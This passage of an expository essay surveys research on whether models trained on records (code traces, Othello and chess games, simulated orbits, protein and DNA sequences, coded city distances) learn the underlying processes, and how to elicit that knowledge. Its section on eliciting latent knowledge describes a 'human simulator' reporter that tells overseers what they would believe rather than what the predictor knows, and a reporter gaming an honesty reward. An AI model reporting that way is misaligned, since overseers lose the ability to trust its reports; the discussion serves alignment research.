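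Most of the models missed most of the failing tests because they were strongly biased toward predicting that a test would pass. The researchers suspect that the models follow what names and comments suggest rather than what the code does. Tests in published projects normally pass, so their bias is at least consistent with the models predicting the usual outcome.

The numerical predictions had a similar flaw. Every model's estimates of memory and running time bunched toward the middle, and most overestimated by at least a factor of ten. Smaller models tended to give round numbers, and one of them repeatedly answered 12,345 milliseconds. The function or line that used the most time or memory was among a model's top five guesses in less than 20% of cases. Code World Model did worse than an ordinary model of similar size in most of the comparisons, and in 247 cases it predicted a running time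 of zero, with the explanation that the time couldn't be calculated precisely. Its training on traces, which list variables but not milliseconds, had not prepared it for questions about aspects of the same programs that the traces omit.

The experiment used only one way of asking, with two to four sentences of explanation requested, so longer reasoning might have produced better answers. It also doesn't distinguish drift toward probable text from an inability to work out running times, since a model that can't work one out does best on log loss by guessing near the average.

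### Computable and contingent records

The return value of `f(6)` follows from the code, but its running time also depends on the computer, whose speed nobody can deduce from a Python file. We can call a recorded token computable if a rule yields it from the text before it, and contingent if it had to be observed or measured. Most real records contain both kinds. In the river log, the dates are computable and the ice records are contingent.

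A model can learn to predict computable tokens it has never seen. Once it has learned what halving does, it can predict the results for a new starting number. But a model that has learned the river log perfectly up to 2025 should still give ice in March 2026 a probability of about 30%, unless it has learned about that winter from another record.

The two kinds also differ in what is new to human knowledge. Python's designers know what each operation does, and their manuals explain it, so a model trained on traces learns a rule that some author already knew. The truths no author holds are the rule's consequences, such as the number of steps from a large starting number that nobody has tried. For the river, nobody knows the rule itself, whether that is the 30% rate or the list of cold winters. Code is therefore strong evidence that next-token training can teach a model a rule from records,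 but much weaker evidence that it can teach one that nobody knows. A fairer test would use records from a process whose rules appear nowhere in the training text.

Each line of a trace also contains nearly everything needed to predict the next, which is true of few natural records. The gauge log has one word per year, so it resembles a list of final outputs. Training on final outputs took Llama to 49.3% on CruxEval, while training on traces took it to 79.7%. An hourly log of air temperature, flow and ice thickness would be closer to a trace, although upstream weather, which it wouldn't record, would still affect the readings.

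A developer could try to get around this by writing a program that simulates the river and generating as many logs as the model can train on. The interpreter would determine every token, and a network could learn the simulation very well. But like the gauge lines a chatbot invented, those logs would record only the behavior of the program that wrote them, and a model could learn about the river from them only as far as the programmer's beliefs about it were right.

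## Testing on games, orbits and biological sequences

Board games, simulated planets and biological sequences have given researchers a fairer test than code. They train a network only on records of a process, with no text that describes it, then check whether the network learned the process or only surface patterns that happen to predict well. They know the rules of a game and the physics of a simulation exactly, so they can tell which it learned. In biology they know only part of the process, which makes checking harder but means the network could have learned something new.

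### Probes, edits and extrapolation

Accurate prediction doesn't show that a network has learned the process behind its data, because a collection of shortcuts can predict the same next token as a correct model of that process. As in the belief-state experiments, researchers can probe the network's activations for a quantity, then edit them to check whether the predictions change to match.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different method, which they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way when its data allow several. The researchers fine-tune a network on a very small dataset and examine how it extrapolates.

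Their simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The text consists of the symbols L, R and "stay", and the walker starts at position 1. "R L R" and "R stay stay" both end at position 2. Suppose a researcher gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 labeled texts. If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, it should give both of these texts the same label, even if it has seen only one of them. Two scores measure this:

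$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the state that text $x$ ends in, and $\hat m(x)$ is the fine-tuned network's answer. The R-IB score is high if the network treats texts alike when they end in the same state, and the D-IB score is high if it distinguishes texts that end in different states. A network that always answered 0 would get a perfect R-IB score but fail on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues average over 100 random labelings and rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

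On the five-position walk, every type of network tested chose a legal next step 100% of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This is probably because the legal steps are the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. A transformer can predict the next token without telling these positions apart, and it can recount from the start of the text for the token after that.

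### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. A transcript lists up to 60 squares in the order of play but omits the state of the board, a hidden variable that a network would have to work out from the moves.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. In its main experiment, a program chose moves at random from the legal ones, so no player's beliefs shaped the text. If eight moves are legal, the next token has 3 bits of entropy, and the network can lower its loss only by learning which moves are legal, which depends on the rules.

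Othello-GPT produced legal moves with high accuracy. A probe that was itself a small neural network could read the contents of the 64 squares from the model's activations, but a linear probe did poorly. This weakened the evidence that the model represented the board, because a more powerful probe might work out the board on its own instead of finding it in the activations. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was at least using something like a board.

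Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed the weakness by showing that linear probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. They also changed the network's moves by adding a single vector at each layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe works even on a network with one layer. This may help the skeptics a little, because one layer has little room to replay a game move by move, so simple statistics of the transcript may reveal much of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven families of language model, which matched moves to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without labeled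 examples of the match.

The inductive-bias probe gave a less favorable result. After training on Othello games, Vafa and colleagues' transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, with a D-IB of 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Another type of network, fine-tuned to output the whole board, often got squares wrong in ways that did not change which moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT's computation as a "bag of heuristics".

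However, the same study has a result that favors the network. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to answer new questions about the board.

| Question about the board | No Othello training | Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which color has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

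Predicting moves had given the network a lot of usable information about discs. Random labels for whole boards are also an odd thing to learn from 100 examples. A network that represented every square perfectly might still generalize square by square and give similar boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB. Generalizing this way wouldn't explain the weak R-IB, because two move orders that lead to the same board should always get the same label. Othello-GPT most plausibly recovered much of the board, especially the parts that decide the next move, and mixed it with shortcuts.

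### Chess players' mistakes

A network trained on chess files can learn about both the players and the rules. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a small network to predict the next character of real games. Linear probes could read both the board and the players' skill from its activations. The board follows from the rules and the moves. The skill estimate is closer to Andreas's author types, since it helps the network predict what a player of that strength will play. When Karvonen pushed the activations in the direction of higher skill, the network's win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. The change probably made the network imitate stronger players, so the result isn't evidence of chess knowledge that no player had.

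OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games as lists of moves, but only games between players rated at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. Ratings are calculated from wins and losses, so the developers were using game results to decide which players' beliefs to keep. The moves were still the ones people had played, including their mistakes.

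Can a network play better than everyone whose games it learned from? Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on game transcripts and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in the dataset. They prove that a change in how the network chooses its moves, called low-temperature sampling, can make this possible. If the network gives move $m$ the probability $p(m)$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

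$$p_T(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(k)^{1/T}}.$$

In a hypothetical position, 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A network that matches these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises this to 73%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 98%. Over ten such positions, a typical player finds every best move in about one game in 9,500, while the network at a temperature of 0.25 does so in about 79% of games.

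Lowering the temperature fails when players share a mistake. If half of them fall for the same trap, 20% find the best move and the rest split evenly among three other moves, a temperature of 0.5 raises the trap's probability to 78% and cuts the best move's to 12.5%. Similarly, Krestnikov's networks did worse when the wrong answers all followed one rule.

Low-temperature sampling therefore gets its extra strength by pooling players' beliefs. In each position where it helps, more players found the right move than chose any other move, so some author held that truth, though perhaps no author could find all of those moves. The improvement also comes after training, when the user chooses to depart from the frequencies the network learned.

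The rules can teach a network to track the board, as they did in Karvonen's experiment. Results can teach it which choices tend to win, including choices that players underrate, and a result at the top of a file lets it use this when playing. But results in weak players' games depend on both sides' mistakes, so they may favor a trap that works only against weak opponents.

### Planets that follow the right path for no clear reason

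In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict the planets' positions very well but could not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that apply to much more than planets. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each as a list of coordinates at intervals of either a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Because the model predicts tokens, they divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller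 than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then applied the inductive-bias probe. Under Newton's laws, positions, velocities and masses determine how the bodies will move, so they made 100 small datasets from simple functions of those quantities and fine-tuned the network on each. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

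A more direct test used the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas, a method called symbolic regression, to find one that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses.

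The evidence supports the claim that the network's force predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five strange theories of gravity. Symbolic regression fits a formula to whatever numbers it receives, so if the predictions are mostly error, the formula describes the error.

Mass is another difficulty. Planets in the simulation varied in mass by a factor of up to 10,000, but a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. The coordinates therefore contain almost no information about it, and no predictor could calculate the force from them alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two force values from each test orbit. They also scaled the solar-system forces so that mass wouldn't matter, and trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. That network's predictions gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

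In a small check, three commercial language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received 450 positions from each of five orbits, along with 10 values of the force that the prompt did not identify as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. These models had surely read Newton's law many times, so a failure of this kind can show that a model didn't apply a law to unlabeled numbers, but not that it never learned the law.

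### Kepler's answer and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original failure partly on the bins. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A linear probe of the original network recovered each bin's true coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. In smaller experiments, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled. The same problem could affect any record whose numbers become tokens, including a gauge log.

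They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added a little noise to the positions the network read during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. With the noise, the continuous version predicted better than the best binned version at every data size they tried. But Newton's law still didn't appear. Given up to 100 past positions, the network represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When the researchers limited it to the last two positions, it represented the force better than the ellipse, with an R² for force of about 0.999.

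Newton's equations suggest why. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3},$$

where $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse by eye, so it must compute the pull to predict well.

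The remedy may not work on the original problem, though. Liu and colleagues used the same $GM$ for every orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass. A network would need at least a third position to calculate how strongly the path bends.

The network with more context also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training on orbits alone therefore favors Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers got Newton's forces only by withholding data. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf argue in *From Observation to Insight* (2026) that training itself must encourage a model to find reusable mechanisms, since researchers can't later extract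 what it never learned.

Kepler's answer still bears on whether training can teach truths no author holds, because the network learned hidden variables from records. The axes of the ellipse appear nowhere in the coordinates, and the network learned them because they help predict the next line. A force law would become useful to learn if the corpus also contained records of moons, tides and falling objects, since one law would then lower the loss on all of them. Neither orbit study tested such a mixture.

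### Proteins and DNA

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as a string using 20 letters. Mutation and natural selection produced these strings, so the text has no author. A protein language model trains on billions of strings by predicting hidden letters. Training uses the same log loss, although the model receives the text on both sides of the gap.

A protein folds into a shape that brings distant parts of the chain into contact. If a mutation changes one of two touching amino acids, the protein may work only if the other changes too, so a model that represents which positions touch can better predict masked amino acids. The contacts are a hidden variable in the same sense as the cold winters. *ESM Cambrian*, from the non-profit research organization Biohub, reports that information about structure emerges in the ESMC models, which were trained without structures, and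 improves predictably with training compute.

A probe for contacts needs some known structures. According to Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, the paper that introduces the latest ESMC, the model's developers fitted the probe on 20 proteins and tested it on 20,775. A probe can learn very little about folding from 20 examples, so any contacts it finds across thousands of proteins must come almost entirely from the language model.

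Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In an example from MIT News, 480 neurons become 20,000 features. *InterPLM* (2024) applied this method to an earlier protein model, ESM-2, and found features that match catalytic sites, zinc fingers and other properties that biologists had already cataloged. These matches are good evidence that a model can learn biology from protein sequences alone, but not that it can learn biology that people don't already know.

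It is less clear whether such models have learned the physics of folding or a lot about particular protein families. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) found both general and family-specific features in ESM-2. UMass' *New Preprint* reports evidence that recognizing familiar protein domains from short motifs drives contact prediction. If so, a model might recognize a family and recall which of its positions vary together, which would work badly on a protein with no known relatives. The blogger Quinn similarly argues that protein models learn a mixture of structure, ancestry and scientists' habits in choosing what to sequence.

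DNA models work on strings of four letters. Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. To estimate whether a mutation is harmful, researchers compare the probabilities that it gives to the stretch of DNA with and without the change:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{mutated}) - \log p(\text{original})$$

A strongly negative $\Delta$ means the mutated version looks unlike DNA that has survived. The score uses no medical labels. *Beyond the Black Box* tested it on 309 variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a hereditary disorder of the blood vessels. Evo 2's AUC, the probability that it ranks a harmful variant as more harmful than a harmless one, was 0.797, where 0.5 is chance. Only 13 of the variants were in the harmless group, and the 95% interval ran from 0.656 to 0.921.

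On a set of 39 variants that several methods could score, Evo 2 did worse.

| Method | AUC on the 39 variants |
|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 0.935 |
| CADD | 0.847 |
| REVEL | 0.828 |
| Evo 2 | 0.708 |

A test of 39 variants in one gene is too small to rank the methods in general. But *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a 2026 review, also finds that DNA models without extra training often do worse than methods that compare related species directly, at least for rare variants and those that matter only in certain cell types. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) reports that most of the best methods combine a language model with other information, but argues that models trained on protein sequences alone can be improved enough to compete. Much of that other information, such as protein structures and the frequency of variants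 in a population, is also recorded data.

### Findings read out of a model's activations

The strongest case would be a fact that nobody knew until someone found it inside a model. In *Life Sciences*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, says it has found one, and calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a neural network.

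The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and its chemical markings, including DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. It then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire broke the activations into features and reported in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* that nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical markings on DNA but not to fragment length.

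Goodfire then checked the idea without Pleiades. It built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The AUC was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.95. A classifier based on chemical markings got 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79, so the two intervals overlap considerably. The combined classifier reached 0.84 on the 25 people but only 0.51, close to chance, on a Parkinson's dataset. This suggests that the signal isn't a general sign of brain disease.

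This check was outside the model, but the same team ran it on very few people. Goodfire says that fragment length might reflect how samples were collected instead of the disease, that the finding has no experimental confirmation, and that tests on larger groups are under way. The result is also weak evidence about pretraining. Pleiades learned to represent fragment length from its training text, but the connection to Alzheimer's came from 81 people with or without a doctor's diagnosis. The model helped by picking out fragment length, which anyone can measure, from many possible signals.

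Evo 2's developers reported that the model has an internal feature that responds to prophages, viruses whose DNA sits inside a bacterium's genome, although no one had labeled prophages for it. *LAMBDA*, an independent study, tested the feature on new genomes and found that its signal was clean in some and noisy or misplaced in others. The feature's average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. These results broadly support the reported feature and show that it is less reliable than the classifier, but biologists already knew what prophages were.

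Other claims concern gene activity instead of sequences. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a working algorithm for blood cell development from scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and reports that the algorithm held up on data from outside the study. Posner and colleagues are more skeptical of this type of model, citing work in which the attention patterns of scGPT and a similar model reflected which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

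The best laboratory evidence comes from designed proteins. Biohub (2026) announced that it had designed new proteins to bind five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the compact designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. The designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so plausibly no author knew that the successful ones would bind their targets. These are the developer's own figures, and the design tool, ESMFold2, is a structure predictor built on ESMC, so the result doesn't come from sequences alone. But experimental structures are also measurements, so the system still learned something new from records.

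Biohub also says that its atlas of 6.8 billion proteins, organized by ESMC's internal features, reveals evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes that existing databases had missed. Its announcement gives no independent confirmation. A link can also be missing from a database without being new to biology. About half the genes of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have no known function. In *Most phage “dark matter” proteins aren’t new*, Goodfire used a protein language model to look for phage proteins that were new to science, and found that most of the candidates only seemed new because the usual annotation methods had missed them.

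## Testing whether knowledge learned from records can be stated in words

Protein and DNA models can't answer questions in English, so researchers had to extract findings from them with probes, classifiers and laboratory tests. With a language model, they can ask. Suppose a model has trained on the thousand travel pages and the gauge log, and someone asks it, "Does this river freeze in March?" Its answer could come from the log or from the pages.

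Log loss does little to make the model use the log, because the loss scores each context separately and the question looks much more like a travel page than a column of dates. To answer from the log, the model would have to store what it learned in a form it can use while processing English. It would also have to treat the question as being about the river rather than about what guide writers say.

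### Beliefs that never reach language

Collin Burns, first author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, described both difficulties in 2022. He imagined a future model that had trained on dated news articles and could predict later ones very well. In an important sense it would understand the world better than people do, but nobody would know how to recover its beliefs.

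He worried that such a model might never connect its beliefs to language. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, has no words for whatever concepts it uses. A language model can use words, but it might estimate the chance of ice only while predicting a log, and not while reading the sentence "The river freezes in March". He also worried that predicting human text rewards a model for representing what a human would say, so a search for the model's beliefs might find that representation instead.

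Burns still expected a model to represent whether a statement is true. Suppose researchers had the correct answers to some very hard questions that the model could answer and no human could. If they put several of these questions and answers in a prompt and added a new question, he expected the model to answer it correctly, because a good predictor that has read a run of correct answers should predict another. To do that, the model must detect that the earlier answers are true. Truth would then help predict the next words, much as a reviewer's mood helps predict the rest of a review. Burns put the probability of his conclusion at about 75% to 80%, but most of that covered cases where developers might need to adjust the prompt or the training.

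Whether correct examples in a prompt lead to a correct answer depends on the probability the network gives to different kinds of speaker. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a speaker who reports what the logs show. Suppose also that this speaker answers each question correctly 99% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary writer. After three true answers in the prompt, the network should give the accurate speaker a probability of 49%, and after five, 99%. But if it starts by giving that speaker zero probability, no number of examples will help. No human author could have served as a model for this speaker, because no author knows the answers. An instrument's log could, since its next entry is often right even where every author is wrong. Records might therefore help Burns's argument, provided that networks generalize from columns of numbers to sentences, which he didn't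 test.

In the discussion that followed, a researcher who accepted most of the argument objected to the step from correct answers to an internal representation of truth. He said the important question is how easy the representation would be to read, and that reporting the truth would have to be simpler than using the same knowledge to write whatever text lowers the loss. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler, so the disagreement was modest.

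Burns's method turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. Without using any correct answers, it then searches the model's activations for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to 1, with one high and the other low. This beat asking the model directly by about 4% on average. But his experiments don't settle the matter, because a feature for "what a guide writer would say" passes the same check. Guide writers reject "the river freezes in March" and accept its negation. Burns said his results didn't show that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from human opinion.

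He did suggest separating them with questions that no human can answer, where the feature for human opinion should be close to 50% while the model's own belief might be far from it. That would work for a river that has a log but no travel pages. It fails for our river because the guide writers are confident and wrong, so both features would be far from 50%. Researchers could perhaps identify the right feature on rivers without travel pages and apply it to rivers that have them, but this assumes that the model uses the same feature for both.

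### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the worry about human opinion into a precise problem. In its invented example, an AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system's core is a predictor trained on camera footage. Given the footage so far and a planned series of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. The predictor therefore learns from records, and it can do so very well without any English.

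Some plans would fool the camera. For example, a thief might swap the diamond for a fake, and the predictor would correctly forecast a picture of a diamond. To make that forecast, it must in some way have taken the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues want to find out from the predictor whether the diamond is still there, so they add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

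Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator ignores that picture and reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone. The two give the same answers on the simple scenes, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ when the footage misleads people, which is when the answer matters most.

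If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator can get a lower loss than the translator by reproducing those mistakes. Suppose people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 10 wrong. The simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while the translator answers every question correctly and so matches 990. If each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%, the simulator's total loss is 14.5 bits and the translator's is 80.8 bits.

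Simple fixes tend to fail in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a reporter that only simulates a human's answers ignores that state. But a reporter could get this reward without being any more honest, by using the state as a random number to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage.

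All of this is worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that both the predictor and the human reason with a network of linked probabilities, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Experiments could still show what real language models do after training on records.

### Learning a city from its distances

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Connecting the Dots* (2024). The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and wrote 5,045 short records for each city. Most records gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away, and none revealed which real city a code stood for. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles, and rounded them to the nearest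 hundred, so that the model couldn't match them to distances it had memorized.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these records ten times, with different code names and wording each time. For known cities at least 2,000 km away that were absent from the training records, its distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. It could also put what it had learned into words. When asked which city a code stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time. The researchers also asked it to pick a common local food from five dishes, four of them from neighboring countries. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. The model gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. It did this without writing out any reasoning, although it had to infer the country from the code and the food from the country.

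Every record and question came with instructions that described the model as an assistant at a company that gives cities code numbers, and told it to answer truthfully about them. These instructions helped because the model didn't have to discover that the records were about real cities.

The researchers tried four other kinds of record.

| Task | What each record showed | What the models could state afterwards |
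|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a coin that might be biased | Which way a coin leaned. GPT-3.5 couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-4 could |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | Python definitions for most of the simple functions, but often not for the more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, neither of them named | Which two functions were in use, more often than a baseline but still poorly |
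| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The hidden values, with a probability of 80% on the right one (GPT-3.5) |

The coin experiment is the closest to our river example, because each record shows one chance event and none states the rate. Some models trained on flips of a coin that landed on its favored side 70% of the time, and others on flips of a coin that did so 80% of the time. When asked which figure was right, all of them preferred 80%, but the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. From the strength of that preference, the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. They calculate that even an ideal learner needs at least 122 flips to choose correctly 90% of the time. By symmetry, telling a 30% chance of ice from a 20% chance with the same accuracy would take at least 122 Marches. Our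 30-line log is too short for that, though it is easily enough to rule out 1%.

Several of the failures are relevant to the river case. The model estimated distances badly for cities less than 2,000 km away, a range that its training records had not covered. It had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the records included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The researchers blame a strong preference for famous cities left over from pretraining, so they used famous cities in the main experiment. If that preference could outweigh distance records, a thousand travel pages could plausibly outweigh a 30-line log.

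Pasting the records into a prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning. Even with up to 200 relevant records, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on questions about the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the cities during training, not when it was asked about them. However, the researchers did not try to optimize the prompts, and they did not let the model reason step by step.

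GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and its distance error was about 180 km. Llama 3 gave similar results on the parity task. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) extended this work by replacing fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. Adding one learned vector wherever the code name appeared produced the same kind of generalization for cities and functions. The researchers suggest that training finds a vector that steers the model toward a general concept it already represents.

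If the researchers are right, the records taught the model that City 50337 is Paris, but everything it could then say about Paris came from text people wrote. The cold winters would be harder to put into words, because no author has listed them and the model may have no concept for the code name to point to. The mixture task, where the hidden fact had no name, gave some of the weakest results. *Connecting the Dots* is good evidence that a model can put a fact learned from records into words, and weaker evidence that it can do so for a fact outside human concepts. The researchers also note that real pretraining text is more varied than their records, which could hurt or help.

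### Numbers that models encode but misstate

A model may also fail to state something its activations contain. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe of their activations picked the larger number 93% to 99% of the time. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes. GPT-4.1, a much larger model whose activations outsiders can't probe, answered 94% correctly.

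This comparison favors the probe, which trained on correct answers while the models had only one worked example in the prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same kind of question, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Much of the gap therefore came from lack of practice at the task. Adding a training objective that made the answer easier for a probe to read raised accuracy to 95%, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. The questions were also artificial. When a probe estimated the size of numbers from scientific papers, its typical error was 19%, compared with 2.3% on the artificial questions.

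A similar gap appears with real statistics. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the continuations with a linear model's estimates from the activations. For population, the text was as good or better and often gave the exact figure. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the activations were much more informative. The written answers clustered on a few values, while the estimates from the activations were spread out but never exact. Across US counties and listed firms, the rank correlation with the true figures averaged 16 points higher for the activations than for the text in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The gap was larger in smaller models.

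For the regional data, activations from a sentence naming the statistic gave better estimates than activations from the county's name alone. The language model therefore seems to contribute something specific to the statistic, rather than encoding only that a county is poor and rural and leaving the linear model to learn from a few dozen labeled examples that such counties have more overdue mortgages. Buckmann and colleagues also improved on the model's text answers without any labels for the statistic being estimated, by combining labels for other statistics with the model's rough answers. Their test doesn't show whether the model had memorized the figures or inferred them, and somebody usually knows official statistics already.

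Part of the trouble is that log loss treats digits as symbols. If the right value is 1.0, it gives no credit to 0.9 for being closer than 0.1 (Su and Lease, 2026, *RELISH*). Su and Lease left four language models unchanged and trained a small additional network to read a number directly from the activations. This approach beat methods that rely on generated text across six datasets. The targets were ratings, such as translation quality, so the result concerns how to get a number out of a model and doesn't show whether the model learned from records.

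A model's description of a pattern can also contradict its own predictions. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value at other inputs, one at a time. In some trials the answers formed a roughly straight rising line, but when the model was given the same points and asked to choose a label for the overall pattern, it sometimes chose "unclear" or even a falling line. In other trials it labeled a rising line correctly. These cases are illustrative, and the paper gives no overall failure rate. Lei and Cooper suggest that a model can predict a single value by continuing a local pattern, but must combine all the points to name the shape. Similarly, a model might predict the river log well and still describe the river wrongly, even with the log in the prompt and no travel pages to mislead it.

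### The probability of a word and the probability of ice

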